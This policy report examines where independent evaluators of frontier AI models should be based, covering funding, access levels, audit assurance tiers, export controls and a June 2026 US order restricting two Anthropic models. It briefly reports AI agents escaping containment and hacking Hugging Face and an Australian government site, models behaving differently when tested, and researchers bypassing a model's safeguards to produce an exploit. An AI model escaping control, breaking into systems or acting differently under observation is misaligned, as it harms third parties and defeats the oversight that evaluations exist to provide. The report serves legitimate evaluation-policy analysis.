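# Choosing a Neutral Jurisdiction for Independent Evaluation of Frontier AI Models

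## What independent evaluators do and why their location matters

Third-party evaluators are organisations that examine frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and are separate from the companies that develop them. They look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or handling pathogens, and for conduct that nobody asked for, such as deceiving users or breaking into computers. Developers run many such tests themselves. Outside evaluators check that work or try other methods, so that the public does not have to rely on a company's claims about its own product.

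An evaluator's host state is the country where it is legally established or does its work, while the home state is the country whose law governs the developer and its exports. The two are often the same. When they differ, this affects which models the evaluator can access, which authorities can demand its files, what it may publish and who will trust the result. In this field, a neutral jurisdiction would be a host state that isn't home to any party to the evaluation and is acceptable to everyone who must rely on the findings. How much such a place would add depends on what evaluators do, who pays them and who reads their reports.

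### Testing a model and auditing a company

To test a model, evaluators give it questions, tasks or staged situations and study what it does. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 this way before the model's release in September. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. METR set five tasks, one of them a restricted version of a public contest in speeding up the training of a small language model, and used the results to judge whether the new model would dramatically accelerate AI research inside Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR cautioned that it had not set out to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its own policies.

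Auditors read a developer's internal documents and data, interview its staff, and judge whether its claims about safety follow from the evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of a report that Anthropic had issued in August and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. API testing alone could hardly have supported that second judgment, since it concerned how fast research was moving inside the company.

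The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by an association of frontier developers, divides the work more finely. Evaluators may confirm a developer's work by rerunning its tests, checking that the tests measure what they are supposed to, or reviewing the reasoning from results to a claim of safety. They may apply their own methods, including attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Or they may supply expertise and staff that the developer lacks. A company can call all three third-party assessment, though the last is closer to contracting than to oversight.

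Apollo Research, an evaluator that began in London, studies whether models covertly work against their developers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it argues that testing finished models misses too much, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test. Apollo was seeking embedded work when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research, who had no such stake, called it "very difficult" to know whether results hold outside the specific settings of the test.

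An evaluator can send requests to an API from almost any country, if the developer and its government allow it. But for an audit, either confidential material must leave the developer's premises or the auditor must enter them. An embedded evaluator's staff work inside the developer with access close to an employee's, so much of its work happens in the developer's home state, even if the evaluator is registered in another country.

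### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

The best-known evaluators are nonprofits. Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded what became METR, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop evaluations, as she explained in TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant amounts of free model access that they provide. It is a Californian nonprofit that evaluates Californian companies, but some of its money comes from public bodies in Europe. The UK AI Security Institute is one of the donors that fund most of its work, alongside foundations and individuals, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

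METR's rules on donations have tightened. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, an undated post, Barnes was open to gifts from individual employees of AI laboratories, other than senior decision-makers, as long as the gifts made up less than half of the group's funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's funding has still grown steeply. CNBC (2026) reported that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024, although commitments and a year's receipts are different measures. The group still had fewer than 50 full-time staff.

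Refusing payment does not remove every incentive. NPR reported that METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free access to products encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Apollo started on philanthropic grants and now also offers a monitoring product. Transluce, an American nonprofit research lab, takes no fee for its current work at OpenAI, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks.

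Commercial firms are more varied. Accenture, a consulting company legally based in Dublin, is placing staff from Faculty, its specialist AI business, inside Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for the work directly. Anthropic (2025) had already announced a joint group with Accenture to sell its Claude models to large firms, with training for about 30,000 Accenture professionals. NPR found no mention of this possible conflict in the two companies' press releases. Anthropic conceded that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. CNBC reports that Vals AI, a for-profit startup that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year and raised $40 million in August.

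Governments run their own evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute, based in London, is part of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is publicly funded. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a federally funded part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. Such institutes can also hire private testers. *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* describes a plan for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services, to develop tests jointly with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and then run them for developers itself. Government evaluators don't need developers' money, and the Frontier Model Forum considers outside evaluators particularly useful in classified fields where developers lack the data. But government evaluators answer to a minister or cabinet secretary, which foreign readers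 may find no more reassuring than funding from a developer.

### From a break-in to a White House accord

Until the summer of 2026, independent evaluation of AI models was a small field that drew little attention. Andrew Freedman, head of the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. In July, AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped containment at OpenAI, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share open-source models. OpenAI asked two METR employees and a contractor to investigate. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and two further invitations brought the total to six. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose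 judgment they rated as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

Other disclosures followed, including one about an intrusion into an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and pledged to put independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea the same day, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and promised outsiders "employee-like access". Within days, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded partner.

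The White House took up the theme on 29 September. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose text The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces at length. Each company undertakes to build four layers of oversight:

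- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks those controls and sees that faults get fixed;
- "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

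The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a testing method. The clause on outside auditors also does not restrict which country an auditor comes from. A signatory could satisfy it with a firm in San Francisco, London or Geneva, or with one it already pays large sums for other work.

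The accord's third layer also promises less than the September pledges, since an auditor can assess a company's controls without anything like an employee's access. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies the internal workings of models, and presented them as part of its commitments under the accord, but critics compared them with what Altman had said. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes were very narrow and none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. The strongest support for her view is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, in which the lab wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.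 OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic has gone further with one partner. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarizes TechCrunch's reporting, says METR's researchers have company laptops, office space and tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

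### Three things called neutrality

Barnes wanted a neutral third party, meaning one that did not belong to a developer. People who debate where evaluators should work use "neutral" to mean two other things, which causes a good deal of confusion.

An evaluator's independence from the company it examines depends on who pays the evaluator, who can end the contract, who can cut text from the report, and whether the evaluator hopes to sell the company something later. Independence comes in degrees, and an evaluator can have it in any country.

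A neutral forum is a place that is home to neither party. Suppose an American developer and a Japanese customer disagree about whether a model is safe enough to use, and they agree to have it tested in London. Neither side then has, or is suspected of having, the advantage of its own courts, although the developer might still be paying the tester.

State neutrality means that a government declines to take sides between rival powers. Switzerland is the usual example. London does not qualify because Britain is a close ally of the United States, and a Chinese ministry would have no reason to consider it neutral between Beijing and Washington.

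METR's work on Anthropic has the first of these qualities but not the other two. METR takes no fee from Anthropic, and in November it published a finding that the company is unlikely to have welcomed. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) summarised it, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive was calling for a slowdown. That is good evidence of independence, although METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR is based in Berkeley and Anthropic in San Francisco, so both are subject to California and US law. A foreign government with a complaint against Anthropic could not consider that a neutral forum. The United States is also not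 neutral in disputes involving China, its rival.

Accenture is nearly the opposite case. It is legally based in Ireland, which belongs to no military alliance and is not Anthropic's home state. But Anthropic pays it for the evaluation, and it also earns money by selling Anthropic's products. A company that described such a firm as an evaluator "from a neutral country" would be telling the truth but revealing very little about the firm's independence.

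### Whether location matters at all

The record of 2026 mostly suggests that an evaluator's access depends on the developer, not on the country where the evaluator is based. METR has close to an employee's access at Anthropic, while OpenAI acknowledges that the scope of METR's assessment there is "less expansive" than METR proposed, although METR's host state and the developers' home state are the same in both cases. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo, which has London roots, obtained four months inside OpenAI for a team of six. Transluce, an American nonprofit, obtained six weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator would not gain bargaining power by moving to Zurich.

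The sceptic's second argument is about money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recalls the American energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from it and ignored signs of fraud. Basing the auditor abroad would not have reduced those fees. The paper proposes a common fund, to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so that no company could reward a friendly one. If that is the right remedy, the choice of country is at most an administrative detail. However, the plan does not address access, and it proposes that the developers' own association set up the fund, so the fund's independence would depend on how well an outside nonprofit ran it.

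The developer's consent is necessary but not sufficient. The developer's home state can forbid what the developer would allow by using export controls, which require government permission before technology goes to foreign countries or persons. The US government used that power in an order of June 2026. The host state also matters, because its authorities can demand an evaluator's records regardless of the contract with the developer. The developer's consent may also become less important. NPR reported this autumn that no law yet requires third-party evaluation, but California has now enacted a framework for independent verification organisations, and a bill in Congress would also rely on them. Under a licensing scheme like the one Fathom has proposed, a government would decide who may test, and an evaluator abroad might not qualify.

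Location affects independence through social ties as well as through law. METR has disclosed that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts staff of AI companies, and that some of the people on one project had close personal relationships with company employees. Those ties come from living in the same few square miles. An evaluator in Singapore or Geneva would have fewer of them, but also fewer people to hire. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably crossed paths with the people under assessment. If the ties come more from the profession than from the neighbourhood, distance would reduce them only a little.

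The sceptic's evidence is weak on whether people outside the United States would believe an evaluation, because nearly all of it concerns American evaluators reporting on American companies to an American public. An AI agent hacked one of the Australian government's websites, but that government was not a party to any of the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed with evaluators. If it wants assurance about the next model, it must rely on people whose access, records and freedom to publish all depend on American companies and American law. Australia is an ally and may be content with that, but a Chinese regulator presumably would not be, however scrupulous METR's staff were and however little they were paid. An evaluator in a third country might be very valuable to such readers, provided that the developer and the US government were willing to let it see the model.

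## Finding out which countries' laws apply to an evaluation

An evaluation may be subject to the laws of several countries even if the evaluator registers in a neutral one. The developer, the testers, the computers that run the model and the readers of the report may be in four other countries. Authorities in any of them may be able to forbid part of the work, demand its records or reject its result. Before comparing host states, the parties therefore need to list the places involved in the evaluation, of which there are usually seven.

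### The seven locations

The developer's home state normally has the strongest hold over an evaluation because of its export controls. For example, on 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) links this to a US export control directive that reportedly limited both models to US nationals. A developer may also favour evaluators at home without any order. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not submit that model to the UK AI Security Institute before its September launch, although similar American organisations had access. The reason has not been confirmed. British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift, but the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6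 Astra before its release at about the same time, so the evidence points more to one company's decision than to a national policy.

Courts in the country where an evaluator is incorporated can order it to produce documents even while its staff are abroad. Incorporation doesn't give the evaluator a right to see any model, however. A private firm in London has no more power to demand access than the UK AI Security Institute, which, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

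Staff nationality can matter even when nobody crosses a border. US law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* explains that the June directive also covered foreign users inside and outside the United States. The directive reportedly extended to Anthropic's foreign employees too. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until the government dropped most of the restrictions about three weeks later. Flying British staff to San Francisco would not have given a British evaluator access during those weeks.

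An evaluation is subject to the law of the country where the computers running the model are located, and often to the law of the country where their owner is based. Evaluators who don't control those computers are also limited in what they can do independently. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that in all three published joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. Singapore and the UK led a 2025 test of AI agents, for which Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated data into Kiswahili, but there is no record of Kenya running a model. The paper also examined twelve African evaluation projects, in which teams that designed their own tests without controlling the computing, funding or model access never had more than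 partial independence. This partly follows from the paper's definition of independence, which includes being able to keep testing without a provider's approval. Even so, if evaluators in a neutral country rented all their computing from one American company, that company could stop their testing by closing the account.

An evaluation's records include the questions put to the model, its answers, interview notes and drafts of the report, and copies can accumulate in several countries. A remote tester keeps one set of transcripts and the developer's logs may hold another, while an evaluator using the developer's laptops may have no files of its own. Any state with authority over the storage, or over the company that runs it, may legally require someone to hand over the data (compelled disclosure). Some states also restrict which data can leave the country. China's Cybersecurity Law requires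 companies to store personal information and "important data" locally and to get government approval before sending them abroad. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such rules can prevent foreign auditors from examining a system remotely.

The contract names a governing law and the courts or arbitrators that will decide disputes. This is the only one of the seven locations that the parties can choose just by writing it down, and its effect is narrow. A clause choosing Swiss law determines how the contract is read and what the parties owe each other under it. It doesn't release an American developer from export controls or stop a British court from ordering a British company to produce its files.

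The last countries to consider are those that rely on the report. An evaluation can satisfy the law everywhere the work happens and still fail because its intended readers won't accept it. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act, requires independent external evaluations if signatories can find qualified assessors. EU law can also depend on where people use a system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) quotes a recital that extends the Act to providers and deployers outside the Union if they intend the system's output for use inside it. That recital concerns companies that supply or use AI, so a London evaluator probably wouldn't fall under the Act just because officials in Brussels read its report, but the developer might, wherever the testing took place.

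### From public queries to model weights

How much of this law matters depends on how much the evaluator sees. Anyone can send questions to a released product without obtaining anything that the public lacks. Beyond that, Brundage and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and study the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning, the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, or some of its activations, which are the numbers that its internal layers compute for each input.
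- White-box access covers all the activations, the architecture and the weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, including training data, source code, logs and internal documents, and special versions without safety training.

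Interviews with staff also matter because documents may not show how the company makes decisions. The labels for levels of access are not fully settled. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places the model's written reasoning under black-box access rather than grey-box. A contract that promised only "black-box access" could therefore include or exclude that reasoning, so the parties would do better to list what the evaluator will get.

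Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels that combine access to the model, information about it and time. At Access Level 1 (AL1), evaluators can query versions from different points in training and versions that do not refuse harmful requests, switch off the filters and read the model's reasoning. They also receive basic facts about training data and safeguards, and have at least 20 business days. AL2 adds fine-tuning (training the model further on the evaluator's own data), word probabilities and details of the developer's test methods. AL3 adds full activations, full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data and more than 20 days. Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates, AL2 for significant jumps in ability and AL3 for still larger ones.

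Developers often fall short of even the lowest level. The 20 business days come from the EU Code, which calls that length appropriate. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, and METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. Time can matter as much as technical access, since an evaluator with a week may not be able to design a new test or repeat a failed one.

Access levels describe what an evaluator receives, while the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues describe how much readers can trust an auditor's conclusions about a whole company.

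| Level | Length of work | What auditors see | What may escape them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API, and limited internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Grey-box access, safety documents, samples of training logs, and interviews across departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
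| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal messages about safety, and any relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with monitoring systems |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, and short-notice inspections of buildings | Unknown methods of evasion; undiscovered flaws in cryptography |

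Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the upper levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. METR's work at Anthropic has since gone well beyond AAL-1. But Reuters reported in October (*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*) that customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. Without access to the architecture, METR doesn't have the white-box access that AAL-3 requires.

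These levels make it difficult to hold evaluations in neutral countries. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China. They think it would probably need government involvement and might need auditors from several jurisdictions. Readers would value a neutral evaluator most in that case, but the work would largely be inspecting machines and interviewing staff in the developer's home state. An AAL-1 audit would be far easier to run from abroad, but its auditors would have to take most of the company's statements on trust.

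### How far more data can replace deeper access

An evaluator abroad could avoid many of these legal problems if it could make up for shallow access by sending more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this possibility in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (25 November 2026). They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job, and varied how deep a probe's access to a model was, how many queries it received and how large the probe was. The probe's size stood for computing power, so the results don't measure the cost of running a frontier model. The researchers ran each combination 64 times with different random starting conditions, on three tasks.

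One task was to measure the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for it, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large. That makes sense, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and an auditor can measure it by collecting enough of them.

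To catch a dishonest developer, the probe had to detect when the developer had answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by how often it ranked a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only the yes-or-no predictions of 1,500 small classifiers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Seeing the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08 to the probe's score. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input added 0.05. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

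The third task was to detect lies told by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. On average, giving the probes access to one internal layer raised their score by 0.13, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probes scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with only 100 transcripts and one layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, they scored 0.98. The probes performed poorly on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these lies.

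Charnock and colleagues had argued that forms of access mostly can't substitute for one another, because some faults are very hard to find from outside however much an evaluator knows about the model. The results on dishonest developers support this argument, but the results on fairness don't. Two of the three tasks used tiny classifiers, though, and none involved hacking, pathogens or a company's internal conduct. Still, for some tasks an evaluator may lose little by being abroad, and for others a developer could send it one layer's activations without sending the weights. An evaluator that suspects the developer of falsifying answers has a harder problem, because it needs both deep access and a way to know that the data come from the model in question.

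### Four ways to arrange the work

Evaluators have obtained their deepest access so far by working at the developer's offices, where the weights stay in place and the developer controls every device. Apollo's team at OpenAI is to see selected unreleased models, training data and evaluation results, monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged, and to talk with researchers, according to terms quoted by thezvi. But working on site doesn't guarantee such access. Goyal and colleagues recount that METR's investigators at OpenAI last summer had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

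The law of the developer's home state governs nearly all work of this kind, including who may enter the country and which visitors may see controlled technology. The evaluator's own state keeps its authority over the evaluator but may find few files there to demand. The risk to the model weights is small. Charnock and colleagues worry more that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how between them. The developer can also watch the evaluator work. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent this, so that a company cannot prepare its next model for the same tests.

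In a remote evaluation, the evaluator's staff stay in their own country while the model runs on the developer's servers. A single session can then fall under the home state's export rules, the host state's privacy and disclosure laws, and the law of any third country where the developer keeps servers. Most remote testing is black-box, but Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that could offer some grey-box and white-box tools while keeping the weights on the developer's machines.

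Deeper access to a model increases the security risk. A skilled user can work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from word probabilities alone. The evaluator also has to trust the responses it receives. Brundage and colleagues list providers that updated a model during a test, severely limited the number of requests or substituted a weaker version when their servers were overloaded. Companies also often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions, which could spoil the test for later use.

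An evaluator would have the most freedom if it ran the model on its own computers. It could repeat or alter any test, conceal its methods and carry on after a disagreement. But the developer would have to hand over a copy of the weights, which would cross the border if the evaluator were abroad. The host state's courts and police could then gain access to that copy, and thieves could steal it. As Solicitors Journal notes, companies that provide models through an API can control access, which is why Anthropic could withdraw its two models in June. It could not have done so if the weights had been on someone else's machines. Frontier models also usually need data-centre-scale hardware, which few evaluators own.

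This arrangement is ordinary for open-weight models, such as the four language models that Goyal and colleagues tested, because anyone can download them. For closed models, Charnock and colleagues found in January that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access. A transfer of weights is still conceivable, since Brundage and colleagues mention custom versions that developers place in a data centre under a customer's control. Presumably those customers pay well and the developers have weighed the risk, so an evaluator would have to offer some other reason to take it.

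A secure facility in a third country would put the work in a building that neither side controls. If no outsider had white-box access to a closed model at the start of 2026, no such facility was offering it then, so the merits of one can only be inferred. Parts of such a facility do exist. Companies planning a merger use "clean rooms", isolated environments in which a few people analyse confidential data. Secure enclaves, protected areas of a chip, can hide code and data even from the machine's operator. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried enclaves on Nvidia chips to protect both sides' material, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

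If the facility held the weights, the home state would have to permit their export and trust the host state's police, courts and guards. Evaluators could then test the model as deeply as they liked. If the facility held only terminals, the weights would stay in the home state and the risk would be much smaller, but the home state could still cut the connection. A suspicious reader would then have neutral supervision and storage of the records, but no assurance that testing could continue. In either case, the developer's staff, data centres and internal messages could not be brought to the facility, so an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit would still require work at the developer's premises.

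The developer's home state, the evaluator's country of incorporation, the nationality of its staff, the law of the contract and the readers' requirements matter in all four arrangements. The table shows which matter most in each.

| Arrangement | Countries whose laws matter most | Depth possible | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the developer's offices | The home state, for access, entry and most records; the staff's countries of nationality, through deemed-export rules | Up to AAL-3 in principle, including interviews; the developer decides in practice | Know-how may leave with the staff; the developer can watch the tests |
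| Remote connection | The home state, for export; the host state, for staff and notes; any country where the servers stand | Mostly black-box; some grey-box and white-box tools possible | Users may infer the model's design; the evaluator must trust the connection |
| Evaluator's own computers | The home state, for export of the weights; the country where the computers stand, for nearly everything afterwards | Full white-box testing of the model, but not of the company | Theft or seizure of the weights; the developer cannot withdraw them |
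| Facility in a third country | The home state, for export; the facility's country, for the building and records; the operator's own country | White-box if the weights are there; otherwise as for a remote connection | Reliance on a foreign state's security; technology still unproven at this scale |

### A London evaluator and a San Francisco model

Suppose a London company has six staff: two Britons, an American, a French citizen, an Indian citizen and a Chinese citizen. A developer in San Francisco wants them to test an unreleased model for hacking ability. They plan four weeks of remote testing from London, then two weeks in San Francisco to read documents and interview employees. This work would be an AAL-1 audit with some extra interviews.

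Because the developer is based in California, US federal law and California law apply. Before anyone sends a query, the parties have to find out whether the model or the documents about it count as controlled technology. Another US government order like the one in June could stop the remote testing overnight.

The same question then arises for each of the six people. Under an order limiting access to US nationals, only the American could continue, and travelling to San Francisco would not help the others. A milder rule might admit the British and French staff and exclude their Chinese colleague. The company could take that person off the project, which would be prudent under American law, but British equality law covers nationality, so the removal might lead to a claim in London. It would also make the team less persuasive to readers in China.

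Incorporating in Britain puts the company under British courts and regulators, and British data-protection law would cover its notes on named employees. None of this requires the developer to give anyone access.

The computers running the model are probably in the United States during the remote phase. If the developer used a data centre in Ireland instead, Irish and EU law would apply there, and the developer might need American permission to put an unreleased model there. The parties should ask where the model is running, because the evaluator can't tell from the interface.

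The records would end up in at least two countries. Transcripts from the remote phase would be in London and in the developer's logs. If the company rented its London storage from an American cloud provider, authorities in both countries might be able to demand the files. Notes from the two weeks on site would probably stay on laptops issued by the developer, and taking those notes to London could require the developer's approval and, for some material, the US government's.

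The developer's draft contract names California law and courts, while the evaluator would prefer English ones. Choosing Swiss law and a Swiss tribunal would give both sides a neutral forum for disputes about payment or redactions. It would not change which laws apply at any of the other six locations.

The developer also wants to cite the report under the EU Code, so the remote phase lasts 20 business days, the length described as appropriate in the Code. A European code has therefore set the timetable for a British company's test of an American model. An official in Beijing who read the same report would care less about the test's length than about the American government's power to interrupt it.

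If the company moved its registration and files to Zurich, Swiss law would largely replace British law for both. The developer's home country, the staff's nationalities, the servers, the readers' requirements and the contract terms would stay the same, and the Chinese employee would need the same permission as in London. The move would be worth making for readers who feared a British court order more than an American export order.

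## Checking whether the developer's government will permit access

The US government can grant and withdraw permission to test an American model within weeks. Between June and October 2026, it cut off British testers' access to two models, restored it, asked developers to hold back new models, and then reportedly dropped that request. The parties to an evaluation should find out early what the developer's government can forbid and how fast it can act.

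### How US export rules reach a tester

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the US Commerce Department's main legal authority for controlling exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Normally, an exporter uses BIS's published list to check whether it needs a licence for its product and destination.

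BIS can also act without the list, by privately telling one company in an "is-informed" letter that a particular export now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to control sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China, and that it doesn't publish them. An evaluator could therefore read every public rule and still not know that the model it is about to test needs a licence.

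Sending a copy of a model's weights abroad is the most obvious way to export it. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the US can also be an export, called a deemed export, and the technology counts as having gone to that person's own country. If a French citizen reads controlled source code in a San Francisco office, the code has legally gone to France. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident as foreign, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. A British tester with a green card would therefore not count as foreign, but a Swiss foundation would, even if it employed only Americans.

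Whether sending questions to a model over the internet counts as an export is disputed. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software was not an export because the customer received no technology or source code. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies widely relied on those opinions, which were still on the BIS website when the Commerce Department took the opposite position in June.

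### The order of June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. It released Fable to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos with fewer safeguards to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The Miami Herald carried a claim by a person close to the company that the government had helped to test Fable and approved its release.

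On the Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's requirement that Anthropic get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened prompt criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone.

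Lutnick cited his legal powers but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* gives the best argument for the government's alarm. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous to release publicly, so if a simple trick could remove Fable's safeguards, the public might already have something close to Mythos.

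Anthropic replied that the trick did no such thing. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to such tricks. If one narrow bypass justified a recall, it wrote, new releases would essentially halt across the industry. It then gave the same task to other models, and every one it tried reproduced the exploit, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence. They address whether this bypass was dangerous, but not whether someone would soon find a worse one, which was presumably what worried officials.

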